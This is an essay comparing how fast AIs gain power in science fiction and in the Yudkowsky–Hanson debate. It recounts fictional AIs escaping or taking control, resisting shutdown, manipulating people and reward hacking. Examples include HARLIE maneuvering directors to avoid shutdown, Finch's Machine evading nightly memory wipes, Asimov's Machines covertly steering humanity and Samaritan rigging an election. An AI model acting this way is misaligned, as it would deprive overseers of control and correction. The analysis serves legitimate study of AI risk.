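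ChipTec's managers then threaten to close the project. Prime Intellect asks Lawrence for the company's secret test data on the Correlation Effect, and in less than a minute it works out a new physics that lets it move matter at will. It tests the theory on infrared light and Lawrence's briefcase. While exploring a nearby hospital, it finds a dying woman of 106, whom the First Law obliges it to save. To get the computing power it needs to do this, it repeatedly copies its circuits into a leftover block of silicon, and becomes nearly ten times as powerful in about twenty minutes.

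Williams points out that the same expansion by ordinary means would have required about a hundred million more processors. At forty thousand a day, ChipTec would have needed almost seven years to make them, and at the original price they would have cost about $1.26 billion. The new physics makes the work about 180,000 times faster. It also supplies the electricity, nearly a megawatt for a twelve-kilogram block, and removes the heat that would otherwise melt the block. By the end of the afternoon, Prime Intellect has disabled every nuclear weapon on Earth.

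Lawrence notices in time. He knows he could go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, which might still work, but he cannot bring himself to kill what he has spent his life making.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) has a gentler version of the same escape from hardware. Theodore, a lonely man in Los Angeles, buys an operating system that learns from experience and calls herself Samantha. They fall in love, while she reads, composes music and gets to know other operating systems. The systems then write an upgrade together that lets them run on something other than matter. By that time she is talking with 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. She compares her life with Theodore to a book that she loves but is now reading slowly, so that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. Like Vinge's lengthening seconds, this suggests that her time is speeding up,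 and therefore that *k* is above 1. None of the systems wants power, and in the end they leave.

### Laws and barriers

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), society has anticipated the self-improvement loop and banned it. AIs are common, and an international police force named after Turing watches them. One character explains that the Turing police will wipe an AI the minute it starts working out how to make itself smarter, then corrects "minute" to "nanosecond". Every AI also has a device wired into it that can destroy it. This law makes sense only if lawmakers expect *k* to be far above 1, since steady growth over ten years would leave time to deliberate before acting.

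In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the law against AIs making themselves smarter fails because an AI called Wintermute can hire people. A wealthy family had it built as one half of a mind, and one of its makers gave it a drive to join the other half. It recruits criminals to break the locks that keep the two apart, including one that opens only when somebody speaks a password aloud, and it kills three Turing agents who get in the way. Once the halves join, the combined mind says that it has become the whole of the world's computer network, that little has changed for people, and that it has begun talking to a similar mind near another star. Gibson depicts the improvement as a single enormous jump and doesn't say whether any others follow.

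In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, published in full in Polish in 1981, the nature of intelligence itself limits how far a machine can improve itself. The Pentagon spends hundreds of billions of dollars on a line of increasingly powerful strategic computers, with earlier machines playing a growing role in designing later ones. Golem XIV is so intelligent that it loses interest in strategy and lectures on philosophy instead. In one lecture, it explains that intelligence comes in levels separated by "zones of silence". A mind cannot reach the next level through small improvements, and it cannot prove from its current level that it will survive the attempt. Higher levels also require more and more energy. After some years Golem falls silent, and the humans do not know whether it has reached a higher level or died.

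This is the only one of the eight works in which becoming more intelligent clearly gets harder as the machine advances. It is closest to the equation with *k* below 1, though the machine advances in separate, dangerous steps rather than along a smooth curve. Lem's machine might also look at the next design and reasonably decline to become it, a possibility Good's argument leaves out.

*A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on Tor.com, explains that Vinge really believes in the singularity, so he has to find ways of preventing it if he wants to write about people having adventures in spaceships. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he does this by making position in the galaxy limit how intelligent a machine can be. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes regions that allow only limited AI, with superhuman AI possible farther out and godlike intelligence at the edge. Human history can therefore continue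 as long as people stay away from the regions where machines can outgrow them.

| Work | What improves | What holds it back | Elapsed time | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Evolution" | Knowledge, then hardware | Need for human intuition, then an unexplained ceiling | Two days from F-1 to the force being, but decades after machines first think | Above 1, then no growth |
| *Colossus* | Knowledge, later hardware | People have to build the hardware | Almost none, as it has the missiles from the start | Above 1 while the computers talk |
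| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Access and code | Supply of computers, fear of discovery | About three years, without secure power | About 1, then lower |
| *Golem XIV* | Hardware and the organization of the mind | Barriers between levels, energy | Years, with no takeover | Below 1, in steps |
| *Neuromancer* | Access to its other half | Police and locks | Unknown, as AIs are already common | Above 1, if the police are right |
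| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | A network, rebuilt from recipes | Construction, position in the galaxy | Days, after a year of human work | Above 1 |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Hardware | Chip-making, until new physics replaces it | About a month, with nearly all the growth in one afternoon | Above 1 after the new physics |
| *Her* | Knowledge and code, then a substitute for hardware | Nothing that the audience sees | Some months, ending in departure | Above 1 |

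The last column is the least certain because two of the machines make only one great improvement before they drop out of the story, and a single improvement can't establish a trend.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Researchers have debated much the same question. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on a blog. Yudkowsky thought that one project could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful by improving its own AI, perhaps in weeks or less, but Hanson thought this very unlikely. A later book collects the posts and related pieces by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala.

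*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) named the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If a mind is given more computing power or better methods of thinking and then designs another mind, the returns are how much better the new mind is. Yudkowsky's case for high returns has three main parts.

- Human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have built cities and visited the Moon. Evolution went on enlarging the brains of our ancestors for millions of years, which suggests that each addition kept paying for itself.
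- Computers have improved exponentially even though the brains of the engineers have stayed the same. If the engineers were themselves programs, and ran better on every new generation of chips, progress should be faster than exponential.
- Steady exponential growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A loop that feeds on itself should therefore either fizzle out or explode, and it would take a coincidence for it to do neither.

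The evidence from brains is suggestive but indirect, because it concerns the gains from larger brains that evolved without being designed. Those brains also came with language and culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the brain alone. The argument about engineers seems stronger to the extent that thinking, rather than factories or testing, limits chip design.

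Roughly exponential growth would not require much of a coincidence. Growth stays exponential for ever only if *k* is exactly 1, but the table of doublings shows that it looks roughly exponential over a thousandfold rise for any *k* from 0.9 to 1.1, which is a fairly wide range. A rise that large would last long enough for the world to notice and react.

Hanson's main reply was that progress comes from many contributors. When farming and then industry made economies grow faster, the gains spread over large populations. No single village or factory got far ahead of the rest, because useful ideas leak and even the best innovators get most of what they use from other people. He expected the same of AI because he thought an intelligent system consists mostly of a vast number of separate skills, so no small set of insights would put one team far ahead.

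One of Hanson's examples was an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. Its founders could tell investors a story much like Good's, in which each set of tools helps to produce a better set until the company outgrows the world economy, but investors would be right to doubt it. Hanson pointed out that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had pursued something like this plan in the 1960s. Engelbart's group produced the mouse and early hypertext, but it did not take over the economy. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that rewrites itself changes the thing that does the inventing, whereas better tools leave their users' brains as they were.

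That answer gives a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show that one project would keep the progress to itself. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that self-improvement gives a project a decisive lead only if it is the fastest way to make progress. If a project could gain more by buying chips, copying rivals or hiring people, its rivals could do the same.

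The speed at which an AI project grows determines how long others have to respond. Suppose that one laboratory does 1% of the world's AI research and starts doubling its output. It needs between six and seven doublings to match everyone else combined. At a year per doubling, the others have more than six years to copy its methods, hire its staff or appeal to their governments. Prime Intellect grows tenfold in twenty minutes, or about six minutes per doubling. At that rate, the laboratory would match the others in about forty minutes, leaving Hanson's contributors almost no time to respond.

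So Hanson is probably right if each cycle of self-improvement takes as long as ordinary research, and Yudkowsky is probably right if the cycles are as fast as those in these novels. They disagreed about how fast the cycles would be in real AI, and stories can't settle that. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on self-improvement and say which historical observations would refute it. Neither curve has become generally accepted.

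### What the stories leave out

Hanson's contributors mostly supply things that a machine can't produce by thinking, such as experiments, hardware and money. The stories tend to cover these only briefly.

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however intelligent the machine running them. Suppose that, in the first series of doublings, such tests take up one month of the initial year, while the other eleven months of work halve each time. The first ten doublings then take 32 months instead of 24, and after that each one takes about a month. This bottleneck turns the explosion into exponential growth, but ability still multiplies about four thousand times a year.

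Campbell includes more testing than most. F-2 tries its death ray on a guinea pig, and its first attempt to create a being of force fails and nearly kills it. Williams's Prime Intellect runs only two quick trials and uses a folder of other people's data, Samantha's upgrade seems to work the first time, and Vinge's recipes make research unnecessary. In real AI research, it can take repeated runs just to tell whether a change has helped, because chance affects the results. Prime Intellect, a company with the same name as Williams's machine, found this when it set AI agents to improve the training of a small model.

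Campbell, Williams and Jonze each introduce new physics at the point where a shortage of hardware should slow the machine down. F-2 annihilates matter for energy and then builds in pure force, Prime Intellect edits reality, and Samantha gives up matter altogether. An author who wants the growth to continue has little choice, because a machine that still needs chips also needs mines, power stations, shipping and the cooperation of millions of people. Jones accepts this constraint, so Colossus has to force people to build its successor, and they can at least try to resist.

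Money hardly appears in these stories outside Lem's *Golem XIV* and Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. In *Golem XIV*, the program's cost is a scandal because the machine that taxpayers wanted as a strategist turned out to be a philosopher. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, money drives the plot. The managers have spent $126 million and threaten to dismantle the machine and accept the loss unless they see results, so it urgently needs to find a practical use for itself. In *Her*, nobody asks who pays for the computers on which Samantha holds 8,316 conversations.

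People who now expect AI to greatly speed up research predict a far smaller acceleration than the factor of thirty billion in Vinge's ten seconds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, a speed-up of perhaps twenty to fifty times.

In Williams's first outline of the novel, from 1982, people needed "a couple of thousand years" to get from instant communication between chips to control over matter. When he wrote the novel in 1994, he "compressed things a bit," according to his notes on the book. He also writes there that he doesn't find the novel's development of AI very realistic, but that several points of the plot needed it.

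## Minds that are evolved, taught or copied

Williams could fit two thousand years of progress into an afternoon because his machine only had to work out the right physics. Other writers assume that a mind needs a past, so they give their machines ancestors, a childhood or another person's memories. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, asks whether consciousness in fiction comes on like "a switch or a dial", and in most of these machines it develops gradually. That makes their takeoffs harder to date, because nobody can name the minute a child became intelligent, and people who breed or raise a machine may disagree for years about whether it is intelligent yet.

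### Breeding machines by usefulness

Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines within a few years of its publication. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, and in late 1862 he anonymously published a dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. The newspaper published his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" on June 13, 1863, under the name Cellarius.

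In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler gives "subservience to the use of man" the part that natural selection plays among animals. Natural selection requires that offspring vary, inherit most of their features, and differ in how many descendants they leave. Butler doesn't list these conditions, but machines roughly meet them. Makers alter their designs, each new model keeps most of the last one, and people stop making models they no longer want. Butler thinks watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. He also finds a rudimentary organ, the small knob under a tobacco pipe's bowl, which once kept the pipe's heat off the table.

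In Butler's account, engineers give machines more power to regulate themselves because such machines are useful, not because anyone is trying to build a mind. Butler thinks this power will eventually do for machines what intellect did for people. He expects people to become the inferior race "in the course of ages", though the machines will have no desires, including any desire to rule.

Butler grants that machines will still need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, so he expects them to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. But people also depend on machines, and he thinks this dependence grows every day. He ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people's servitude has already begun. People in Butler's letter lose control irreversibly just by getting used to their conveniences,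 whereas in *Answer* they lose it when a machine fuses a switch.

In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler turned the letter into a treatise that persuades a whole country to destroy its machines. The treatise begins, in the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, with an imaginary observer who sees the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. The observer would have ruled out consciousness ever developing there, so people who look at a steam engine and rule out machine consciousness may be making the same mistake. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that machines could never think, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, since the moon was also once a hot ball and consciousness didn't develop there.

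The treatise also argues that the machines' need for human help should not comfort readers, since red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to reproduce. The writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. After a long dispute about a laundry mangle, the Erewhonians eventually agree on a cutoff and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

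### Breeding minds by culling them

Butler's process takes ages because people choose among machines one generation at a time, without a particular goal. Someone trying to create a mind could choose faster. In Chalmers's version of this argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

In *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), this plan comes from Daniel Cliff, a billionaire with an extraordinarily fast new processor. Cliff tries to hire Julie Dehghani, the best AI researcher of her generation. She tells him that speed alone won't help, because the field is a maze and not a highway. He answers that evolution got through the maze once, and that he doesn't want to wait another three billion years. She then objects on moral grounds, roughly as follows.

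1. Evolution works through failure and death.
2. On the way to a human-level mind, a great many creatures will be able to suffer.
3. Whoever runs the process on purpose therefore inflicts that suffering on purpose.
4. Nobody deliberately inflicted the suffering that led to human beings, and they could not have come to exist in any other way. Cliff can't plead either excuse.

Cliff replies that he will keep the suffering to a minimum, that the creatures will be grateful to exist, and that somebody worse will do it if he doesn't. Only the survivors and their descendants could be grateful. Dehghani asks how Cliff's project would stop a worse rival, and Cliff has no real answer. His best defense is to deny that the early creatures suffer in any way that matters, and he relies on it for most of the story.

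Cliff hires someone else and fills a simulated world, Sapphire, with crab-like animals called Phites. In one session he keeps a few thousand promising ones and erases ten million others. After about eighteen months the Phites can work out what other Phites know. By the end of the second year they are at least as clever as chimpanzees but have no language, so he starves them, hoping they will need to plan and talk to survive. Hundreds of millions of tribes die. When the survivors finally speak, he finds the word "grief" in an index of their conversations and abolishes death that night.

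Creatures pass his test only by mourning the ones he has already killed, so the result comes too late to prevent those deaths. Dehghani's objection applies to culling but not to all selective breeding, because a breeder can leave an animal out of the next generation without starving it.

More than two years pass between the first conversations and the Phites' escape, but Cliff keeps Sapphire frozen for about two of them. He freezes it for eighteen months while his staff write software to monitor the Phites' ideas, and for another six months when the Phites improve their own brains and adopt a language that nobody outside can follow. Once they reach equipment that lets them experiment on real matter, they take less than a day to master particle physics and escape into a small universe of their own, taking the hardware with them. Their escape causes an explosion that burns most of Cliff's body.

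A mind running at a million times human speed would get almost 1,400 years of thought in twelve hours. Yet Cliff's assistant guesses that the Phites got only forty or fifty years ahead of human physics. They started from nothing, and their accelerators had to run in real time.

Cliff means to control the Phites' goals. He first plans to breed them for gratitude and later has the software suppress unwelcome ideas. But their strongest motive, the desire for children, comes from the evolution he used to make them. He has made them infertile because the computer is full. He tries editing the desire, but they keep attempting to have children out of custom and grief. Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of reviews, includes one by a critic who compares Cliff with Frankenstein and cheers when his creatures find their own way out.

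### Raising a machine

Dehghani builds robots that play with colored blocks beside human infants and learn language from adults' baby talk. Cliff thinks she is wasting her talent, but several other authors have preferred her approach.

In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), the psychologist David Auberson guides HARLIE, a company's computer, from childhood toward adulthood, mostly by talking to him. HARLIE is about a year old when the story begins, and the plot covers some months more. His personality follows a human model, and he very much wants to stay switched on. Because the company will shut him down unless he proves useful, he designs a vast machine for answering questions and maneuvers the directors into backing it. Gerrold is much more interested in the conversations than in how they change HARLIE's circuits, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the novel technologically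 unsophisticated.

Roger Zelazny and Greg Bear add an emotional shock to the machine's education. The robot in Zelazny's *Home Is the Hangman* absorbs its operators' guilt because they steer it through an intimate mental link. When it returns to Earth after years alone in space, the operators assume it wants revenge, but it has come to terms with what they passed on to it. The AI in Bear's *Queen of Angels* has been running for years when disappointment makes it self-aware, within the few days that the novel covers. Bear's researchers test for self-awareness with a joke. The AI's original goals were the mission and the curiosity that its designers gave it.

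These shocks are more plausible as causes of self-awareness than of intelligence. Guilt might well make a capable machine think about itself for the first time, but it wouldn't give the machine the ability to plan or speak.

The opening of Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) describes a whole childhood in technical detail. In the thirtieth century, a community of software people grows a new citizen, who has no parents, from "a string of instructions like a digital genome", as quoted in the Encyclopedia. Built-in drives make the infant seek patterns and information. It learns to see, then to understand speech, then to recognize that it is one of the people it has been watching. This takes days in the outside world, because everyone in the community runs hundreds of times faster than biological humans. There is no takeoff, since the world is already full of such minds.

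### Chiang's twenty years

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), much less of a mind's development can be sped up. A company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", talking virtual pets that start out knowing practically nothing. They need a few subjective months to learn to see, move their limbs and predict how objects behave, but the company runs this stage at high speed, so it takes about a week. The company then slows them to real time, because they have to learn language and manners from people.

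One of the trainers is Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper who teaches shapes with colored blocks. Blue Gamma selects for temperament as much as for intelligence. When a digient seems resentful, Ana flags it and the developers leave its genome out of the next generation. The developers also decide what digients find rewarding, such as a scratch on the head or virtual food, but a digient's later goals come from its experiences. One owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging another that has fallen over and hurt himself. Natasha immediately pushes somebody over, hugs him and looks up for more praise. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the trainer wanted.

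Both the company and its customers look for shortcuts in raising digients. When the digients pick up a swear word days before the launch, the company restores them all from a three-day-old copy, which erases their memory of first rolling down a hill. A customer twice restores a naughty digient to an earlier state, and it turns naughty again both times. Ana warns her that if she keeps restoring it, she could spend months with an animal that never gets any older.

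The Cultural Gutter's *A Gift* (2010) notes that the story moves mostly in jumps of a year, and Chiang follows the characters for more than a decade. No digient gains any power over people. Near the end, Ana fails to interest a company in Jax, the digient she has raised, and concludes that there was never a quick way to make him. She reasons that a machine can gain the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world only by spending twenty years there, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". *On Incompressibility*, an anonymous essay in the voice of a language model, quotes this passage and agrees with it, though its narrator admits that nobody trained it in real time.

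In the literal sense, a string of symbols is algorithmically incompressible if no computer program shorter than the string can print it. A very short program can print a million zeros. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Human experience, unlike a series of coin tosses, has patterns that could shorten a record of it. Chairs stay where people leave them, and most days resemble the day before. If experience had no such patterns, nobody could learn anything from it.

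Ana's claim that twenty years of experience take twenty years to live through is too strong even within Chiang's own story, where Blue Gamma fits several months of infancy into a week. The digients have to learn in real time because their teachers are human, and a person can't hold a conversation at fifty times normal speed. In *Diaspora*, the infant's companions think as fast as it does, so it doesn't have to wait for them. A first generation of digients might need twenty years and then raise the next one in months, but they would be teaching it more about digients than about people. Cliff's improved Phites show where that could lead. They taught one another so quickly that nobody outside could understand what they were saying.

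### Learning from other people's words

Today's language models are a more direct test of Chiang's claim than any story, because developers train them on a record of experience that the models never had. As with other neural networks, developers repeatedly adjust the model's connections to improve a score, which at first depends mainly on how well the model predicts the next piece of text.

Developers train large models on several trillion words in a matter of months. A person reading 250 words a minute, without ever sleeping, would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. The models of 2026 can write software, explain why a joke falls flat and give sensible advice about a quarrel between neighbors, though nobody spent twenty years raising them.

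So the claim that experience takes as long to acquire as it took to live looks wrong, at least for a good deal of common sense. A weaker version is still true, because people had to live through all those years before they could write about them, and training only shortens the time it takes to read what they wrote. Training is also an inefficient way to learn, since a child hears perhaps a hundred million words by its early teens, and even a trillion words of training text is ten thousand times as many.

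Text also leaves things out. When Blue Gamma's mascots borrow a robot body, they can't stop touching carpets and the gritty treads on the stairs, because their virtual world has hardly any textures. A model can read that a stair tread is gritty, but it can't learn from text what nobody has written down, such as how a particular office really works or whether a new drug is safe. Learning these things takes experiments, practice or time with people, and some of these can't be sped up.

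Chiang was right, more basically, that general ability would come from experience and not from hand-written rules. Few other authors have taken an interest in how that works. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, argues that recent science fiction mostly continues to explore twentieth-century questions about sentience, love and revolt. Even Hugh Howey's 2018 story "Machine Learning", about robots building a space elevator, contains little machine learning. Walton also objects to the idea that machine learning systems teach themselves, since people choose the data and the scoring standard. Those choices, like Blue Gamma's food pellets, shape much of a trained system's behavior.

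### Copying a person

Even if a machine needed twenty years of experience, only the first one would have to spend twenty years acquiring it, because later ones could be copies. Blue Gamma can sell a copy of a trained mascot as easily as a newborn. Uploading also avoids the wait, by copying the mind of a person who has already grown up.

Copying a mind avoids the problem of designing intelligence, because the people who copy it don't have to understand how it works. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate that machine, and that a good enough emulation would be an AI. The hard part is instead knowing which details of a brain matter, recording them all, and building a computer that can run the result. Small animals are the obvious place to start, and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* begins with uploaded lobsters.

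qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) takes the form of an encyclopedia article from the future. *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) explains it as the human equivalent of FlyWire, a project that maps the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. A fly has about 140,000 nerve cells and a person has some 86 billion, so the human job is roughly 600,000 times as large, and a map still isn't a running mind.

In "Lena", Miguel Acevedo becomes the first person to leave a working copy of his mind, in 2031. The copy is a fairly willing worker at first, and as the LessWrong page *[Fiction] Lena (MMAcevedo)* notes, court rulings deny the living Acevedo any right to restrict its use. An industry grows around using such copies as workers. The copies share Acevedo's goals, so operators have to trick or pressure them into doing tasks he would have refused. Even after decades, the copies never gain any power. They have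 a human mind's abilities, but other people control when they run, what they are told and when they stop.

In Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), the copy controls its own hardware. Extremists shoot the AI researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet, and his wife Evelyn and a friend upload his mind before he dies. Once online, he makes a fortune on the financial markets, which Evelyn uses to build a data center in a desert town. About two years later, he has microscopic machines that heal injured people and connect them to him. He seems to keep the goals he had in life, above all to give Evelyn the repaired planet she wanted, though his friends doubt that he is still Will. A computer virus finally stops him, but it also shuts down the internet and much of the world's electricity.

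| Work | Elapsed time | Where the goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| "Darwin Among the Machines" and *Erewhon* | Ages, or until people destroy the machines | Human usefulness, as the machines want nothing |
| "Crystal Nights" | Over two years, mostly frozen, then less than a day | Evolved drives, above all the wish for children |
| *When HARLIE Was One* | About a year, plus some months | A human model, Auberson's guidance, fear of shutdown |
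| "Home Is the Hangman" | Years, with no takeover | Its operators' feelings, then its own reflection |
| *Queen of Angels* | Years of running, then days, with no takeover | Its mission and designed curiosity |
| *Diaspora* (opening) | Days, with no takeover | Built-in drives, then the company it keeps |
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | More than a decade, with no takeover | Bred temperament, rewards and attachments |
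| "Lena" | Decades, with no takeover | Acevedo's own wishes, under pressure from operators |
| *Transcendence* | About two years, until the virus | Caster's and Evelyn's wishes |

### How copies would change the pace

The first upload might change very little. If a copy of a good engineer ran at normal human speed on hardware that cost a million dollars a year, few companies would want one. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the same copy would cost about $31,000 a year after a decade, much less than an engineer's salary in a rich country. Companies would then have a reason to run as many copies as they could find chips for. Because copying an engineer takes only as long as moving a large file, while training a human one takes more than twenty years, the number of engineers could rise suddenly even if prices fell gradually.

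A hundred copies of a person at normal speed and one copy at a hundred times normal speed both do a hundred years of work in a year. But the hundred copies have to divide the job between them and all share one person's blind spots, while the fast copy can work through a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Neither approach speeds up experiments or deliveries. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for these, even infinitely fast thought makes the project only ten times faster.

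Running a copy of Acevedo faster does not make it cleverer. If enough fast copies worked together and controlled their own hardware, they could bring about a takeoff in the sense of decisive power without producing a mind cleverer than a human one. Chalmers makes the related point that emulation may reach human level but offer no obvious way to go beyond it, because there is no better brain to scan.

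The most likely way around this is trial and error. The copies could alter one copy slightly, see whether it thought better, keep the change if it did and try again. Egan's Phites improve their brains this way, through thousands of small changes whose effects they feel. The process would be quick because each trial would start from a saved adult instead of an infant. It would also bring back Dehghani's objection, without the uncertainty that Cliff relied on. Cliff could tell himself that a crab's hunger was shallow, but every failed version of an uploaded engineer would be a person who remembered agreeing to the scan.

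## How fast the stories run, and why

Chiang's digients spend more than a decade growing up and never control anything, whereas Brown's calculator becomes a god in a minute. The table compares thirteen stories, grouped by form. The sample is hand-picked and favors well-known stories with clear timelines, so percentages calculated from it would not apply to science fiction in general.

| Work | Date | Form | Trigger | Elapsed time | One system or many |
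|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Evolution" | 1932 | Short story | Machines design a better machine | Two days from F-1, or decades from the first thinking machines | Many |
| "A Logic Named Joe" | 1946 | Short story | A factory flaw | About a day, with no takeover | One |
| "Answer" | 1954 | Short story | Every computer connected | A minute at most | One |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | 1965 | Short story | Telephone exchanges connected | Less than a day | One |
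| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | 2010 | Novella | Breeding and teaching | More than a decade, with no takeover | Many |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | 1966 | Novel | Sheer size | Well over a year, with no takeover | One |
| *Colossus* | 1966 | Novel | A deliberate defense project | Almost none | Two that join |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | 1977 | Novel | A program that spreads and rewrites itself | About three years, without secure power | One |
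| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | 1992 | Novel | Recipes in an ancient archive | Days | One |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | 1994 | Novel | New chips, then new physics | About a month | One |
| *Terminator 2* | 1991 | Film | Learning after activation | 25 days at most, then less than a day | One |
| *Her* | 2013 | Film | Learning and a joint upgrade | Some months, ending in departure | Many |
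| *Transcendence* | 2014 | Film | Uploading | About two years, until the virus | One |

Nine of the thirteen stories have a single system. In six of them ("Answer", "Dial F for Frankenstein", *Colossus*, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and *Terminator 2*), the machine gains decisive power over people, and this never takes much more than a month. The five stories that clearly last longer all end without a takeover, so their times measure how long the author follows the machine. It might have needed much longer to win, or might never have won.

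Slow takeovers do exist in fiction, but none of these thirteen is one.

### Asimov's four Machines

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines have taken over the world so gradually that its elected leader hasn't noticed. In 2052, four enormous computers, known as the Machines, each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. Like any robot, they must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids harming human beings. War, unemployment and famine have ended, and people follow the Machines' advice because it is good.

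The Machines were designed indirectly, in ten steps, and no human can check the result. A team of mathematicians spent several years calculating a brain that could do similar calculations, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on. This resembles the chain of designers that Good described fifteen years later, except that people take part in every step and the first step alone takes years.

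Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about some small failures. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is falling behind. He asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, and it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation." After visiting all four regions, he suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike taking orders from computers. He thinks its members are ignoring instructions so that the public will lose faith in the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the group.

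The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. Her argument runs as follows.

1. Whenever an executive disobeys, his disobedience becomes data for the next problem. The Machine can then adjust its instructions so that he does the right thing by disobeying them.
2. The Machines serve everyone, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity as a whole.
3. Losing the Machines would do humanity great economic harm, so they have to protect themselves.
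4. The small failures are therefore deliberate. They cost the Society's members their jobs and companies, and do them no more harm than necessary.

Nobody can stop the Machines, she adds, because they control the economy completely. Byerley finds this horrible and Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. (She also thinks that Byerley is probably a robot.)

Calvin says the Machines were already running the world when Byerley took office in 2044, and she doesn't give a date when this began. Her career goes back to robots that couldn't speak, so the process takes decades. Only two people in the story work out what has happened, and one of them admits she is guessing.

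Asimov is less clear about whether the Machines have general intelligence. Calvin first describes them as so specialized that they have no personality. A regional official points out that they can't replace cotton buyers, who judge a tuft by feel and can't explain how, so there is no data to feed in. Yet by the last page Calvin says the Machines understand human psychology as a whole. Her point about disobedience might explain how they learned some of it, but not the rest.

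### A decade per chapter

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) spreads its takeoff over most of a century and has no central machine. Kirkus Reviews calls the book a "fix-up", a novel made by linking earlier stories, and places its opening in the second decade of this century. Manfred Macx, who gives his inventions away, gets a call from what claims to be a Soviet-built AI trying to defect. *Hadron Age SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022) explains that the callers are really uploaded lobsters that want to get away from people.

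The blog post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* collects the news bulletins in Stross's chapters. Most chapters are set about a decade apart, but two decades pass between the sixth and seventh, and far more before the ninth. By the fourth decade of the century, the solar system's computers can perform a million instructions per second for every gram of matter in the system. By the fifth, they can perform about a thousand times as many, which is steady exponential growth at about one doubling a year.

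Growth then stalls because almost all the remaining matter is in planets. It resumes when people and other minds start taking the planets apart. In the sixth decade, self-aware corporations make humans obsolete. By the eighth there are about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species, and by the ninth most people who can leave the inner solar system are trying to, before their incomprehensible descendants dismantle the Earth for its matter. A bulletin dates the singularity to roughly a billion seconds (about 32 years) earlier, but adds that "nobody's quite sure when, or indeed if" it happened.

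A takeoff that is slow on this scale still brings drastic change. In Stross, one decade contains more technical progress than all earlier history, and the decades look slow only beside a story like *Answer*.

The blog post calls the outcome reasonably nice, but according to a comment under it signed by Charlie Stross, most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter. The comment also identifies the narrator as Macx's robot cat, Aineko, a superintelligent AI that finds people easier to manipulate when it looks like a pet. The survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. On this reading, the novel centers on one scheming AI even though it has thousands of competing minds.

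According to the comment, Stross wrote the original stories for a magazine between 1998 and 2003. Each has its own plot and a handful of characters, and much of the takeoff happens between stories or in the bulletins. This covers seventy years efficiently, but readers mostly learn about the change by being told.

### Two machines and 103 episodes

The television series *Person of Interest* ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016 and lasts about 74 hours. Harold Finch, a billionaire, has built a surveillance computer called the Machine that warns the American government of terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch and a former CIA officer, John Reese, try to prevent them. For most of the first two seasons, the show is a crime drama in which the Machine supplies the leads.

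Flashbacks show that Finch spent years teaching the Machine after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Earlier versions lied to him or tried to escape, and he destroyed them. He didn't fully trust the one he kept either, so he made it erase its memories every night. The Machine got around this by setting up a company whose employees typed the memories back in each day without knowing what they were typing.

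A rival called Samaritan goes online at the end of the third season. John Greer, who controls it, connects it to the government's surveillance feeds and hopes it will rule. Finch taught the Machine that every person matters, but Samaritan freely sacrifices people to produce an orderly society. It rigs an election, manipulates markets and hunts the Machine's allies. By the end of the fourth season, the Machine survives only as a compressed copy in a briefcase. Finch eventually destroys Samaritan with a virus that almost destroys the Machine too.

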